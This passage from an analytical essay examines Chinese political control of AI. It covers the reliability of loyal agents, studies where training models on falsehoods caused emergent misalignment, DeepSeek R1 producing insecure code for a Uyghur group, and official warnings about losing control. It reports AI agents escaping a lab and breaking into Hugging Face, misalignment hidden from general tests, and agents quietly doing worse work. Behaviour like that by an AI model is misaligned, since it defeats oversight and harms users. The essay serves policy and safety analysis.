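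A ruler would also need a loyal agent to be much more reliable than a censor needs a chatbot to be. China's national standard passes a model that refuses 95 percent of the questions it should refuse. A security system that made the loyal choice 99 percent of the time would still make about ten disloyal choices in every thousand. The most important choices would come during a coup or an uprising, and the developer could only test the system for those in simulation.

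### Loyal to whom

The Party seems to be a single principal (the person or body an AI system obeys). It has a clear hierarchy, Xi Jinping has concentrated power at the top, and the list of twelve core socialist values has not changed since 2012.

But the Chinese Communist Party's leaders and policies do change, sometimes very quickly. In 1969 the Party's constitution named Lin Biao as Mao Zedong's successor. Two years later Lin died in a plane crash while fleeing the country, and the Party denounced him as a traitor. An AI system trained in 1970 to be loyal to the leadership would have needed urgent retraining. Policy can change just as abruptly. A chatbot trained in November 2022 to defend strict Covid controls would have contradicted the government by January 2023.

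A developer could avoid this problem by training a system to obey whoever holds a certain office, whatever their policies. That would suit the ruler until a rival took the office or stole the credentials. Autocrats have often protected themselves from coups by dividing power among several armed services that watch one another, and they might divide control of AI in the same way. Different groups would then control different systems, which would make it harder for any one set of values to become permanent.

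### When training on falsehoods affects other behaviour

Political training might also change a model's behaviour in ways that nobody intended. Researchers have found that training a model on harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly in other tasks too. CrowdStrike suspected that this effect, called emergent misalignment, was behind R1's insecure code. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowingly Wrong* that examples with no harmful content can have the same effect if the model has already learned that they are false.

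Researchers trained copies of Qwen3.6, a model from Alibaba, on wrong answers about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. In one set of trivia answers, the mildest error put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid and the worst had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. They then asked the copies general questions unrelated to the training. The share of misaligned answers was 4 percent after training on mildly wrong arithmetic and more than 60 percent after training on the most absurd arithmetic, which caused little loss of general ability.

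A second experiment was closer to censorship, because it changed one fact at a time. For each of 12 real events, the researchers wrote two sets of false training examples. For one set, they had told the model writing the answers to assert the false version and never admit that it was false. For the other, they had described a world in which the false version was true, with consequences that followed from it. They measured how far the trained model still represented the truth as:

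*m* = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / *s*

The scores come from a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and estimates how strongly the model represents each statement as true. The divisor *s* is the spread of scores on unrelated prompts. A high *m* means that the model outputs the falsehood while still representing the truth internally. Models with a higher *m* gave more misaligned answers. For the first kind of training, the correlation was 0.96, excluding an outlier about Pluto. The coherent story caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

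Censored models seem to meet the condition that caused trouble in these experiments, because they often retain the facts they deny. When Casademunt and colleagues asked Qwen3 models to judge their own replies, the models could usually identify the false ones.

If the result extends to politics, superficial propaganda could have worse side effects on a model than thorough propaganda. A model that learned about the Tiananmen killings in pre-training and was then trained to deny them would face a contradiction that a model pre-trained only on a detailed official history would not. Fear of these effects could give a regime another reason to control pre-training data.

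It is far from clear that the result extends to politics. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues list censorship as a subject for future work and note that training a model to deflect questions differs from teaching it false facts. They also used only one inexpensive training method, on models from two families. Qwen3.6 gave few misaligned answers after the mildest arithmetic training, which is slightly reassuring because Alibaba had presumably given the model some political training before these experiments.

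General questions could miss a narrower effect, though. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues cite earlier research in which additional harmless training hid misalignment from general tests but left it in place on prompts resembling the original training examples. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that bad behaviour was strongest on prompts that the original model represented as close to the training data. The rank correlation between distance and bad behaviour averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Political training should therefore affect an agent that drafts reports on Xinjiang more than one that schedules aircraft repairs.

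CrowdStrike gives an example of how such an effect might appear in a longer task. It asked R1 to build a complete web application for a Uyghur group, and R1 produced one that looked finished but let anyone open the administrator's page and see users' data. The website R1 built for a football fan club also had flaws, but they were much less severe. CrowdStrike repeated the Uyghur test and found serious flaws every time, but it didn't report how many times it ran either test.

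Researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that measured rates of misalignment change substantially with the judge and the threshold, and that a single rate can fail to distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. Studies might therefore disagree about whether the same censored model is dangerous or just less capable.

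### Tests designed for censorship

China's filing procedure gives officials access to a model before its public release and the power to delay that release. Both would be useful for other kinds of safety work. An official who can make a company retrain a model because of its answers about Xi could also make the company retrain a model that helps people make malware. According to The Straits Times, Chinese standards also envisage independent researchers testing open models.

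However, the existing tests would have to change a great deal. They check answers to lists of questions, and an agent can give perfect answers while doing something harmful. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, made this point in an October 2026 interview (Zhang, 2026, *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*). He said that monitoring needs to shift from content to behaviour, and warned that thousands of agents could coordinate faster than people can supervise them.

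The tests also come too late for some dangers, because they apply only when a company wants to offer a service to the public. In July 2026, agents that had escaped from OpenAI broke into the systems of the model-sharing website Hugging Face. A Chinese laboratory could have a similar accident with a model it never planned to release.

Some evidence suggests that censorship crowds out other safety work. The national standard dropped its advice on long-term dangers, which according to Bit Wise had also covered malware and biological and chemical weapons. But regulators may have moved the subject elsewhere. In September 2024 China published a separate AI safety framework that covered much more extreme dangers.

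### The fear of losing control

The 2024 framework, issued under the internet regulator's guidance, did not rule out that future AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a governing principle. Miailhe said a third version, published in September 2026, also named this risk. In July Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control.

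*如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay signed Qing Yuan and published in November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, gave the bluntest warning. It said that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and even threaten human survival. It also warned that military AI could escalate a conflict through faster command systems and mistakes by algorithms. The journal's website ran the warning again on 27 November in an extract, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

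*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan said an essay in a Chinese journal contained the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. jacquesthibs cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that it doesn't call for slower development. Most of the essay concerns international cooperation, including each country's right to choose how it governs AI. That principle would also protect China's content rules from foreign criticism.

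This fear could make rulers more cautious about giving AI power. After Trump met Xi in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's account of the meeting gave little detail. If rulers keep people in the chain of command because they distrust machines, those people can still refuse an order, as Xu Qinxian did.

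"Human control" of AI could mean control by a single ruler with an obedient army of machines, and much of the research needed to keep AI under control would also help that ruler. The fear of losing control is therefore a good reason to expect rulers to delegate to AI more slowly, but not to expect them to share control of it.

New AI legislation could make China's intentions clearer. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation. Xi had called in July for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses. A law that held systems inside companies and ministries to the same political conditions as public chatbots would be much better evidence for the extension than anything now available.

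### What outsiders can't observe

Outsiders can't test a Chinese military system or read the instructions a ministry gives its contractors. They usually can't examine a company's unreleased models either, and those are the most likely to be much more capable than today's public ones. Even with a public model, a question-and-answer test would probably miss a loyalty that appeared only in rare circumstances. As Liu and colleagues note, researchers can find and count deleted social media posts, but only the user sees a chatbot's refusal. If an AI agent did a worse job without saying so, even the user might never notice.

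The evidence on public models also goes out of date quickly. CrowdStrike published its test of R1 ten months after DeepSeek released the model. Casademunt and colleagues did their most detailed work on two Qwen3 models small enough to run on a single processor, the larger with 32 billion parameters. According to Zhou Li's *从技术变革到全球治理* (2026), Kimi K3, released four months after their study, has 2.8 trillion, almost 90 times as many. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro three months before the company released the official version in August. Companies can also change a filter or a system prompt at any time without announcing it.

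Researchers can download these models for now. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a Reuters report from July 2026 that Chinese regulators were considering restrictions on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. If they restricted access, foreign researchers might have to study China's political control of AI using models that its government and companies no longer relied on.
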